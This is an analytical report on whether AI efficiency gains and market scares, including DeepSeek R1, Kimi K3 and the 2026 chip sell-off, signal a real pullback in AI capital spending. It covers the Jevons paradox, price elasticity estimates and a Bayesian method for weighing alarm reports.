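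The assumption that others could copy DeepSeek was sound. Within five days of R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had applied similar training to a much smaller model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's score on a competition test rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to reproduce R1 in full.

But a laboratory that copies an efficient method can still buy all the chips it had planned to, and use them to train a better model or serve more users. Investors who expected orders to fall assumed that laboratories wanted a fixed amount of AI, which [the evidence on cheaper AI and demand] makes doubtful.

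### What the buyers did next

The biggest buyers of chips gave their capital-spending forecasts within two weeks of the fall. Meta announced its 2025 forecast on January 24, the last trading day before the fall, and repeated it with its results on January 29. Alphabet said on February 4 that it would spend about 43% more than in 2024, and Amazon gave its $100 billion forecast on February 6.

These announcements are weaker evidence than they seem, because the companies had probably settled most of their budgets before anyone worried about DeepSeek. Their later decisions are more informative because they had months to study R1 first, and all three raised their spending forecasts that year.

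Chip sales did not fall either. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Use of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who find it easy to switch, so the loss of share was probably smaller elsewhere.

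DeepSeek's release was therefore a false alarm about spending, although the gain in efficiency was partly real. Selling Nvidia could still have been reasonable. If investors had thought there was a one-in-three chance that R1 would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall would have been about right, so the fall does not show that most of them expected demand for chips to shrink.

### Kimi K3 and a different set of losers

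Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It ranked third on a combined index of tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so it was about as close to the best American models as R1 had been. But it was not especially cheap. Although Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, half as much as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running all the tests in the index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

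Taboga compared share prices around the two releases using the closing prices on the first and last day of each period. The Kimi K3 period covers two trading sessions, compared with one for DeepSeek.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
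| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

The two broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Companies that sell computing fell furthest after DeepSeek released R1, while the biggest falls after Kimi K3's release were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that also sold nearly leading models and had few other businesses. Taboga concludes that investors treated R1 as news about how much computing AI needs and Kimi K3 as news that one more company could supply good models at the going price. Shares in large Chinese companies with their own models, such as Alibaba and Tencent, hardly fell in July. This fits Taboga's explanation, because those companies have many other sources of income.

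Taboga cautions that the figures are raw returns, not adjusted for how the shares would have moved without the releases. Companies were also reporting results during both periods, and in July investors were selling chip shares for other reasons and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The effect of the releases may even have been larger than the falls, because good news at the same time may have hidden part of it.

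A crude adjustment is to subtract the change in the Nasdaq 100 from the change in Nvidia's shares. Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the index in January 2025, but only 1.5 points more in July 2026. So even after the adjustment, Nvidia did much worse in January 2025, and that difference matters most for computing.

The evidence about the Chinese laboratories is weaker. Zhipu AI and MiniMax had not yet gone public in January 2025, so nobody knows how far their shares would have fallen when R1 came out. They might have lost a third of their value then too, because they competed directly with a much cheaper model.

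Kimi K3 does not explain most of that summer's losses either. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that chip shares fell 20.6% in July. The two days around the model's release account for less than a third of that drop. The index had also peaked on June 22, more than three weeks before anyone could use the model.

A new competitor also has to buy or rent chips. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending forecasts later that month.

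### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Chip shares had recovered to within 10% of their June peak by October 6, when the Nasdaq Composite reached a record. They then fell for eight sessions in a row, losing 15.7% in total, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026), while the S&P 500 had lost only 1.6% by October 19. By the end of November the chip index had lost a quarter of its value in two months but was still 33% higher than at the start of the year.

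The worst day was November 5, two days after the American midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5% and the S&P 500 by 4.4%, as AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports. AP lists three worries: borrowing had become so expensive that companies might build fewer data centers, AI shares might be overpriced, and the Democrats' victory had made it more likely that governments would force pauses in construction.

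Analysts quickly estimated the size of the political risk. UBS estimated that pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-center capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, now expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still thought spending would easily exceed $1 trillion that year, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026). Some of the threatened capacity could move abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether it needed to build outside the United States.

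The table compares that day with two later ones. The figures for November 25, and for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft on November 5, are from before the market closed.

| | November 5 | November 25 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −12.3% | −7.3% | −6.4% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −8.7% | −7.8% |
| Amazon | −2.5% | −5.4% | −1.7% |
| Alphabet | −2% | −5% | More than −2% |
| Microsoft | −2% | −3% | More than −3% |
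| Anthropic | Not listed | −2.1% | More than +4% |
| Main news | Elections, cost of borrowing | Doubts about returns, tariffs, inflation | OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's late accounts |

On November 5 the hyperscalers' shares fell much less than the chip makers', as one would expect if investors feared that fewer data centers would be built. A hyperscaler that cannot build keeps its cash, and its existing data centers become more valuable, while Nvidia loses a sale. If investors had mainly feared that customers were losing interest in AI, Amazon and Microsoft should have fallen further, because they rent computing to those customers.

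Some of that day's news was about Microsoft's Texas decision and its closer supervision of neoclouds, so treating Microsoft's withdrawals and the fall in share prices as separate warnings counts some of the same news twice.

Amazon and Alphabet fell further on November 25, when investors were more worried about whether AI spending would pay for itself. But the United States had also just proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners, and inflation figures had made higher interest rates more likely, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026). Dell, which sells AI servers, fell by 7% despite raising its revenue and profit forecasts.

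The first bad news of the autumn to come directly from customers arrived on December 4. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Its latest model, GPT-6.2, had not impressed customers. Shares in Oracle, which had leased most of its new data centers to serve OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

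Anthropic's shares, however, rose to a record that day, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news site 每经网. Investors evidently thought OpenAI's customers were going to a competitor, or at least that Anthropic did not share OpenAI's problem. If customers were only switching, the industry's total demand for computing might hardly change. But Oracle would still be in trouble if OpenAI could not pay for what it had ordered, and Anthropic would not necessarily want the same buildings.

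### What Nvidia's price implied

Nvidia's business was growing fast while its shares fell. Nvidia reported on November 17 that its quarterly revenue had risen 103% in a year to $115.8 billion, and it expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. Worldwide chip sales in September were 147% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026), although higher memory prices account for some of the increase. These figures reflect orders placed months before, so they are consistent with investors' worries about 2028.

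At the end of November an Nvidia share cost $152.55. The company had earned $2.70 per share in its latest quarter, or $10.80 at a yearly rate, so investors were paying about 14 times its current profit. If they demanded a return of 10% a year, the formula above implies that they expected profit to grow by only about 3% a year from then on. The price would also fit a 40% jump in profit in 2027 followed by no growth at all. Investors doubted that Nvidia's boom would last, but we can't tell from the price whether they expected it to end in 2027 or 2029, or whether they expected customers to buy fewer chips or only to pay less for them.

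Problems at Nvidia itself probably explain part of its 25% fall in November. Jensen Huang left as chief executive that month and returned within two weeks, and in early December the company said it had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls and would file its quarterly accounts late. Broadcom, which designs AI chips for Google and others, fell by less than 1% in November. But Marvell, which makes networking chips for AI data centers, fell by 26%, so the losses were not confined to Nvidia.

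Nvidia's shares cost $142.62 just before the DeepSeek fall and only about 7% more at the end of November, 22 months later. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled over the same period, so the share price reflected almost none of the growth in AI computing.

Large falls in chip shares have sometimes come before slumps in chip sales. Before 2026, the chip index had last fallen by more than 10% in two consecutive months in 2008, and Ehsan lists earlier cases in 2000, 2002 and 2004. Worldwide chip sales fell in 2001 and 2009 but rose in 2003 and 2005.

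## When cheaper AI raises spending: the Jevons paradox

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 assumed that laboratories would buy fewer chips once they could train and run models more cheaply. As the worry spread, Microsoft's Satya Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that people would use far more AI as it became more efficient. Others in the industry made the same argument, which is 160 years old and depends on how much more people buy when the price falls.

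### Coal and iron

The economist William Stanley Jevons first made the argument in *The Coal Question* (1865). He expected more efficient engines to increase Britain's coal use, not make its coal last longer as some people hoped, because they made coal power cheaper and therefore worth using for more businesses. He pointed to Scotland, where ironworks cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds between 1830 and 1863, yet total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output rose about thirtyfold.

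Cheaper iron was only one cause, because railways were spreading in the same decades and needed so much iron that the ironworks would have sold much more even at the old price. The effect of lower prices is also hard to isolate in AI, where use has grown for several reasons at once. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that one generation of Google's AI chips was 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the previous one, while Google warned that AI's growing energy demand could make it harder to cut emissions. Both facts fit Jevons's argument, but Google could have needed more energy for other reasons.

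### When extra use outweighs the saving

Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and usually express it as a share of the expected saving. Suppose a company halves the computing that each AI answer needs. If customers want the same number of answers, the company needs 50% less computing. If they want 40% more answers, it needs only 30% less, so the rebound cancels two fifths of the saving. Total computing rises only if customers want more than twice as many answers. Economists call that backfire, and it is what people mean by the Jevons paradox.

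The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If e is the same at every price, then

Q = k × p^(−e)

where Q is the quantity, p is the price and k stands for everything else that affects demand. Spending, S, is price times quantity:

S = p × Q = k × p^(1−e)

A lower price raises spending if e is above 1, because the exponent is then negative, reduces it if e is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if e is exactly 1. The elasticity does not have to be constant. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) applies the same condition to small price changes along any smooth, falling demand curve.

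Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal when prices fall as fast as they have for AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The table applies the formula to that fall and to a much smaller one of 40%. A value of 1 means no change.

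| Elasticity | Use after a 13-fold fall in price | Spending after a 13-fold fall | Spending after a 40% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 21.7 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 46.9 | 3.61 | 1.29 |

If the price of AI falls 13-fold, spending rises by two thirds when the price elasticity of demand is 1.2. When the elasticity is 0.8, spending falls by two fifths, even though people use nearly eight times as much AI.

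The formula describes what customers spend on AI, and it applies to spending on computing only if sellers pass their savings on. Suppose the computing needed for a task falls 13-fold, but sellers cut the price only fivefold and keep the rest of the gain as profit. With an elasticity of 1.2, customers buy 6.9 times as many tasks and spend 38% more, but sellers need 47% less computing. Chip makers could therefore lose orders while AI companies' revenue rises.

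The formula also assumes that customers can buy as much as they want at the going price. In March 2026 S&P Global reported that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply. If customers want 150 units of computing and a cloud company can deliver 100, a 30% gain in efficiency lets it do the work of 130. That is still less than customers want, so the company needs every chip it has ordered, whatever the elasticity. During a shortage, efficiency mostly reduces unmet demand, so the fact that chip orders haven't fallen since 2025 is weak evidence of what would happen once supply caught up.

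### Prices per score, per token and per task

The table's two price falls come from different ways of measuring the same market. For the 13-fold estimate, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. At the end of January 2025, it cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye add that the cost of a score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

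This measure suits a buyer who always wants the same result and switches to the cheapest model that delivers it, but few buyers do that. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet throughout 2025, customers on the OpenRouter marketplace paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the model that produced the median token improved from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of intelligence. Customers mostly used the gain to buy better models instead of paying less.

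How fast the price per token falls therefore depends on how a researcher adjusts for quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways. It tracked each model's own price, which hardly moves after release, and it estimated what a token would cost if its capability stayed constant. The constant-capability price fell much faster, entirely because new models offered more capability at similar prices, but it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) made a similar adjustment with a different measure of capability and found a larger fall.

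Price per task also depends on how many tokens a model uses. If the price per token halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens, each task costs 50% more.

| What the price buys | Fall per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | About 7% | Zhu |
| A token of constant capability | About 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%) | Zhu |
| A token of constant capability | About 70% | Zhang and colleagues |
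| A given benchmark score | About 92%, or 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| A completed task, adjusted for quality | None established | Zhu |

The last row does not refute Epoch AI. Zhu had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, all from a single measurement in mid-2026. Estimates based on benchmarks also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

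A business deciding whether to use more AI weighs more than these prices, because it also pays staff to set up the system and check the results. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work, argues that the relevant figure is the total cost of a usable result. Suppose AI does a task for $1 and a person checks it for $9. If the price of the AI falls 13-fold, the total only drops from $10 to about $9.08. Even if demand for the finished work has an elasticity of 1.5, the business orders only 16% more of it, and its spending on AI falls by 91%. If the model instead became reliable enough to halve the checking, the total would fall to $5.50 with no change in the price of AI, so better models can raise demand much more than cheaper ones.

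### How strongly buyers respond

Demirer and colleagues tried to measure the elasticity directly. On OpenRouter, several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, which change frequently. A simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing companies that host the same model gave 1.08, which rose to 1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5.

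Even 1.11 overstates how much the whole market responds to price. Suppose one host cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% more traffic, all from a rival that runs the same model. That host's customers are sensitive to price, but total AI use hasn't changed. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host for each request partly by price. The researchers concluded that falling prices were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

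The estimates do not settle how demand responds to price in the long run, because companies may take time to decide how much to use AI. A firm will not redesign its customer service because one host cut its price, but it might after prices have fallen for two years. Daily data cannot capture that delayed response. The estimates also exclude closed models such as Claude, whose prices change too rarely to show how customers would react.

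Studies of older cloud services also give mixed results. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's rented computing in 2013, but more recent estimates are lower. One study found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines (rented shares of a server), and only one category, made up of large customers, was slightly above 1. Another study found about 0.5 in a different setting. Demand may have become less elastic as the cloud matured, but the studies' methods differ too much to be sure.

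With so little direct evidence, researchers have made opposite assumptions. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* assumes that demand for AI has an elasticity above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) sets it between 0.2 and 0.7 in an energy model, because computing is a small part of the value customers get from AI. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a measurement. The data best support a short-run elasticity below 1 for the whole market, but the long-run figure is unknown.

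### Why use grew so much anyway

These modest elasticities seem hard to reconcile with the growth in AI use. Traffic on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Taboga calls the growth in AI use and chip sales after DeepSeek's release the Jevons paradox in practice, but growth after a fall in price doesn't by itself show that the lower price caused it.

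Over a typical leading model's first year on sale, total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold, while the price of a token of constant capability fell by about 70%. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the formula would put the elasticity at roughly 3, far above any of the measured values. With an elasticity of 1.1, the price fall would have raised spending by only 13%. Either the long-run response is several times as strong as the short-run one, or most of the growth had other causes. OpenRouter's revenue also grew faster than that of the largest AI developers, so there is somewhat less growth to explain in the whole market.

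Better models are probably the main cause. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses, and price competition accounts for almost none of the loss. A leading model's share of programming traffic halves in about nine weeks, but its share of translation does not shrink, presumably because older models already translate well enough. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic likewise found that capability seemed to matter more than cost to businesses, whose most common tasks tended to be relatively expensive. Anthropic has reason to welcome that result because it sells some of the most expensive models, but the result is consistent with the marketplace data.

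Lower prices and better models partly overlap as explanations for higher spending. A more efficient method can give customers last year's model for less or a better model at last year's price, and most have chosen the better model. Efficiency may therefore have raised spending considerably by improving models, rather than through the simple price response that Jevons described. Based on the measured elasticities, spending could fall if models kept getting cheaper but stopped getting better, even though recent history appears to support Jevons.

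Token counts also exaggerate the growth in useful work because, as Taboga notes, reasoning models and agents need more tokens for each task. A token from a small model takes less computing than one from a large model, so demand for chips does not necessarily rise in proportion to token counts.

Revenue and rents are better evidence about computing. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 41% in the second quarter of 2026 and 48% in the third, according to Constellation Research and Bishop. Amazon told investors that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, Fitzgerald reports. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. None of these figures isolates the effect of cheaper AI answers, because the cloud figures include non-AI computing and Anthropic's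 total includes research.

Neoclouds raised the prices they charge to rent chips in 2026, while the cost of achieving a given benchmark score was falling. If efficiency had reduced the need for chips by more than new uses added to it, rental prices should have fallen. Even allowing for higher memory prices, this is good evidence that demand for computing grew faster than efficiency in 2026, whatever caused the demand.

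Meta expects its Muse models to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, yet it raised the low end of its capital-spending range in October 2026. Meta presented the gain as a way to make Muse profitable, since the models were still "very compute-intensive to run". To keep the same chips busy, Meta would need ten times as much use, or would have to put the freed capacity into larger models, longer answers or research. Meta had placed most of its 2026 orders before any such gain, so its 2027 budget will be a better test of whether cheaper AI raises its spending.

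### Reasons to doubt that it will continue

People can reach a point where they want little more of something even at a much lower price. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) estimated that the price elasticity of demand for light in Britain rose to about 1.7 in the nineteenth century, then fell well below 1 in the twentieth, when most people already had bright homes. A forecaster in 1890 who assumed the elasticity would stay high would have badly overestimated the later growth in spending. Demand for AI could level off in the same way, possibly years earlier for some uses than for others. A person has only so many questions to ask a chatbot, but a company could run thousands of software agents day and night if their work were worth more than it cost. The case for continued growth therefore depends mostly on agents.

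Energy economists have looked for Jevons's effect for decades and have usually found a partial rebound, in which extra use cancels only some of the savings. Sorrell's review *The Rebound Effect* (2007) concluded that in rich countries, increased use typically offsets less than 30% of the savings from more efficient heating, cooling and cars. Someone with a more efficient boiler might heat an extra room, but there is a limit to how warm people want their homes.

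Those cases are poor guides to AI, because household heating is a mature use with an obvious limit. Sorrell thought large rebounds were more likely for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, especially early in their spread. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* cites research that found large rebounds in computing and electronics too, because cheaper computation leads people to invent new uses for it. The energy studies are a good reason not to treat the Jevons paradox as a law, but they do not show that the rebound in AI will be like the one in household heating.

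The people who cite the Jevons paradox most loudly also tend to sell computing. Nadella had an obvious reason to reassure shareholders in January 2025 that demand would soar, but Microsoft had frozen new leasing months earlier and was giving up sites, which is odd for a company that expects to need more capacity. Microsoft then ran short of capacity that spring, so Nadella's view proved more accurate than his company's building plans. Three of the four researchers behind the OpenRouter estimates worked at Microsoft or Amazon, and their doubts about the Jevons paradox ran against their employers' interest, which makes their finding somewhat more credible.

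Some of the fall in prices may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. If the companies had to cover their full costs, prices could rise, and price-sensitive customers who had bought more as prices fell would cut back.

### What efficiency does to timelines

A fall in AI spending usually suggests slower progress, unless each dollar buys enough additional capability to make up for it. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends on computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that gets three times as much out of each chip and halves its training budget. It can still train its next model with the equivalent of 1.5 times its old computing, so that model should be better.

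When a company cites efficiency to explain a smaller budget, the efficiency gain can offset the cut only if it is larger than forecasters already expect. Suppose that in a normal year the amount of computing triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing grows ninefold. If a spending cut reduces the growth of computing to 1.5-fold and algorithms improve as usual, effective computing grows 4.5-fold and progress slows. Algorithms would have to become six times as efficient to restore ninefold growth.

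Epoch AI's 13-fold figure does not show whether such a gain has occurred, because it measures the cost of using models, not of training better ones, and part of the fall may come from cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. A lab with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments, which makes it harder to find the next efficient method.

Efficiency gains help the leading AI laboratories as well as those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, from a performance effect, in which everyone can train a better model with the computing power they already have. A laboratory with 100,000 chips can adopt an efficient method published by one with 2,000, and the larger laboratory will usually be the first to reach a new level of ability.

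The access effect is visible in open models. The best ones that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A laboratory therefore cannot rely for long on revenue from a model it has already built, and has a strong reason to spend any savings on a better one, whatever the price elasticity of demand. Such rapid catch-up also makes the spending riskier. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model keeps only about 4% of its original revenue share after a year. Rapid market growth has made up for most of that loss, but if growth stopped, laboratories would have only months to earn back the cost of each model, and lenders might become reluctant to finance the next one.

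Using less computing to serve customers can speed up research even when total spending falls. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips to answer customers and 40% for research. If it halves the computing needed for each answer and customers don't request more answers, it needs only 30% of its original chips to serve them. It could then give up 20% of the original chips and still have 50% for research, a quarter more than before.

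## How to tell a genuine pullback from a false alarm

A company can cancel a lease without cutting its computing budget, and it can cut that budget without doing less research. A forecaster who reads about a cancellation therefore has to estimate how much it raises the chance of a sector-wide fall in spending, and how much such a fall would delay AI. On reasonable assumptions, a single report should move a forecast by weeks.

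### What one report is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a genuine pullback will begin within a year, and an analyst then reports that a hyperscaler has cancelled leases. How much the forecaster should revise that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if a pullback is coming than if it isn't.

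Imagine 100 years like this one, 10 of which lead to a pullback. If such reports appear in 60% of the years that lead to a pullback and in 30% of the others, they appear in 6 of those 10 years and 27 of the other 90. So 6 of the 33 years with a report lead to a pullback, or 18%. Odds give the same answer more quickly:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 2 = 2/9

Odds of 2 to 9 are a probability of 2/11, or 18%.

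If a year passes without such a report, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 6%, because only 4 of the 67 years without one lead to a pullback. Someone who raises the estimate after every alarm but never lowers it in quiet periods will end up expecting a crash whatever happens.

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate because there have been few pullbacks. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows only one yearly fall since 2020, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. Alarms were common in 2025 and 2026 while spending rose sharply, which suggests the ratio for a typical report is low. But nobody knows how much more common alarms would be before a real fall.

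The 10% starting point is also a guess. In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch put the chance of a significant pullback by the end of the year at 13% (*Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures*, 2026). Much of that 13% covered the risk that whoever judged the question would read it literally and count a few cancelled megaprojects as a pullback even though total spending rose. FutureSearch considered a real fall in total spending before the deadline practically impossible.

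A higher probability may refer to a different event. In April 2026, *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, a small play-money prediction market on Manifold, gave a 39% chance. It resolves "yes" only if major news outlets describe a lasting downturn as an AI crash or something similar, and a long enough fall in the share prices of three leading AI companies can count as the downturn. The market could therefore resolve "yes" even if no one cancels a chip order.

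### Why several reports can count as one

Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability from 10% to 47%, and five would raise it to 78%. Many people reason roughly this way when they list a dozen bad signs, but multiplying the ratios is valid only if each report would be just as surprising without the others.

TD Cowen's notes about Microsoft in early 2025 don't meet that condition. Once its analysts had found that Microsoft was leaving sites, they were likely to write about it again whether or not a pullback was coming. If the chance of a second note was 90% with a pullback coming and 80% without one, that note has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. A third note with the same chances has the same ratio, and all three notes raise the probability of a pullback to about 22%. But the February 24 note should have lowered that probability, because the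 analysts reported that other companies were taking up the demand.

Events with a common cause need the same treatment. In the autumn of 2026, higher interest rates and the American elections made investors nervous about CoreWeave's bonds, neocloud share offerings and Nvidia's shares. Bloomberg Intelligence then lowered its spending forecast, partly because of those bond prices. A forecaster should ask how much more likely higher interest rates make a pullback, and count most of the resulting falls as part of that evidence, not as separate signs.

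Multiple reports provide stronger evidence when they draw on different sources. Chip makers' sales, data-center vacancy rates and chip rental prices come from separate sources, so an analyst's mistake about one wouldn't affect the others. They aren't fully independent, though, because demand for AI affects all of them.

### Six tests

A fall in spending matters most if it is sector-wide. One company can lose a customer, change its accounting or build too much while its rivals expand. The best check is to add up the largest companies' spending forecasts using unchanged definitions. FutureSearch's question used a sensible threshold of a cut of at least 15% in forward guidance at two or more companies. The largest possible real cut by any of the big four in 2026 was Microsoft's 3%.

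Even the sector's total spending can mislead. In Vanguard's figures, it fell slightly in 2023 while spending on AI was growing rapidly. The fall came mainly from Amazon, which cut back on building warehouses and delivery centers after the pandemic. That same year, Microsoft was so short of AI chips that it rented some from Oracle.

A forecaster should also check whether another tenant took the space, because a cancellation reduces computing capacity only if the site stays empty. Leasing totals for the whole market are better evidence than a single named replacement. An empty site without electricity is weak evidence about demand either way.

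A fall is a genuine pullback only if weak demand or a shortage of finance caused it. Late power connections and redesigned buildings can delay computing just as much, but buyers still want it. Companies prefer to blame suppliers, so their explanations need outside confirmation, such as a date from the grid operator or an admission from the supplier. FutureSearch judged that the cancellations of 2026 overwhelmingly reflected problems with power, permits and equipment. It cited a SemiAnalysis finding that forecasts of the capacity hyperscalers were building for themselves in North America had moved by only about 1%.

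Cuts to chip orders are a more serious sign than cuts to buildings, because chips go into use within months and companies often hold more sites than they need. A loss of demand should also show up early in chip orders, since companies can slow them more easily than construction. But strong chip orders can't rule out a fall in demand two years away. Land and power are better signs of that.

A fall in capital spending should last at least two quarters before anyone treats it as established, because delivery timing can lower a single quarter's spending, as it did at Microsoft in early 2025. Results for the last quarter of 2026 arrive in early 2027 and results for the following quarter arrive in the spring, so nobody could confirm a fall that began in October 2026 until then. A forecaster can raise the probability of a pullback in the meantime.

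Rental prices for chips are the best way to distinguish weak demand from scarce financing, because they should fall if customers leave but stay level or rise if only lenders pull back. Demand probably wasn't weak in the third quarter of 2026. Prices for older Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% that quarter, Thoelcke reports in a summary of CoreWeave's results, and Oracle kept 97.9% of its AI chips in use.

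Falling chip rents would be less conclusive, because chips normally lose value as they age, as Nvidia's H100 did even while spending boomed. Rents falling much faster than usual while more chips sit idle would be stronger evidence.

### Verdicts on the alarms of 2025 and 2026

The percentages in the table are rough judgements of the chance that each verdict will still look right at the end of 2027. Where the verdict is "unresolved", the percentage applies to the more likely explanation.

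| Alarm | Most useful evidence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia falls 17% after DeepSeek's release, January 2025 | Chip sales and the largest buyers' budgets rose | False alarm about spending, with a real efficiency gain | 95% |
| Microsoft drops leases and sites, early 2025 | Oracle, Google and Meta took up demand, and leasing reached a record | Real cut at one company, false alarm for the sector | 95% |
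| Amazon pauses lease talks, April 2025 | Amazon spent about 30% more than it first forecast | False alarm | 95% |
| CoreWeave cuts its spending forecast, November 2025 | A building was late, and spending roughly tripled in 2026 | Delay | 95% |
| AI shares fall after Kimi K3, July 2026 | Amazon and Alphabet raised their forecasts that month | False alarm about spending | 90% |
| Microsoft lowers its 2026 forecast, July and October 2026 | Three quarters of the cut was accounting, the rest late deliveries | False alarm | 90% |
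| Microsoft leaves Loughton, October 2026 | The site had no prospect of grid power until the 2030s | Supply problem | 95% |
| Microsoft gives up Oracle's servers, November 2026 | The chips were old, and other customers still paid more to renew | Replacement of aging chips | 80% |
| Microsoft turns down more capacity in Texas, November 2026 | No public reason and no named replacement | Unresolved, probably cost and delay | 65% |
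| Neocloud bonds fall, autumn 2026 | Chip rents and customer prepayments rose | Genuine shortage of finance, limited to neoclouds | 75% |
| AI shares fall, October to December 2026 | Chip sales were still rising, but 2027 budgets were unknown | Unresolved, probably slower growth and not a fall | 65% |
| OpenAI's revenue stalls, December 2026 | Two months of figures, while Anthropic's shares rose | Unresolved, probably customers switching | 60% |

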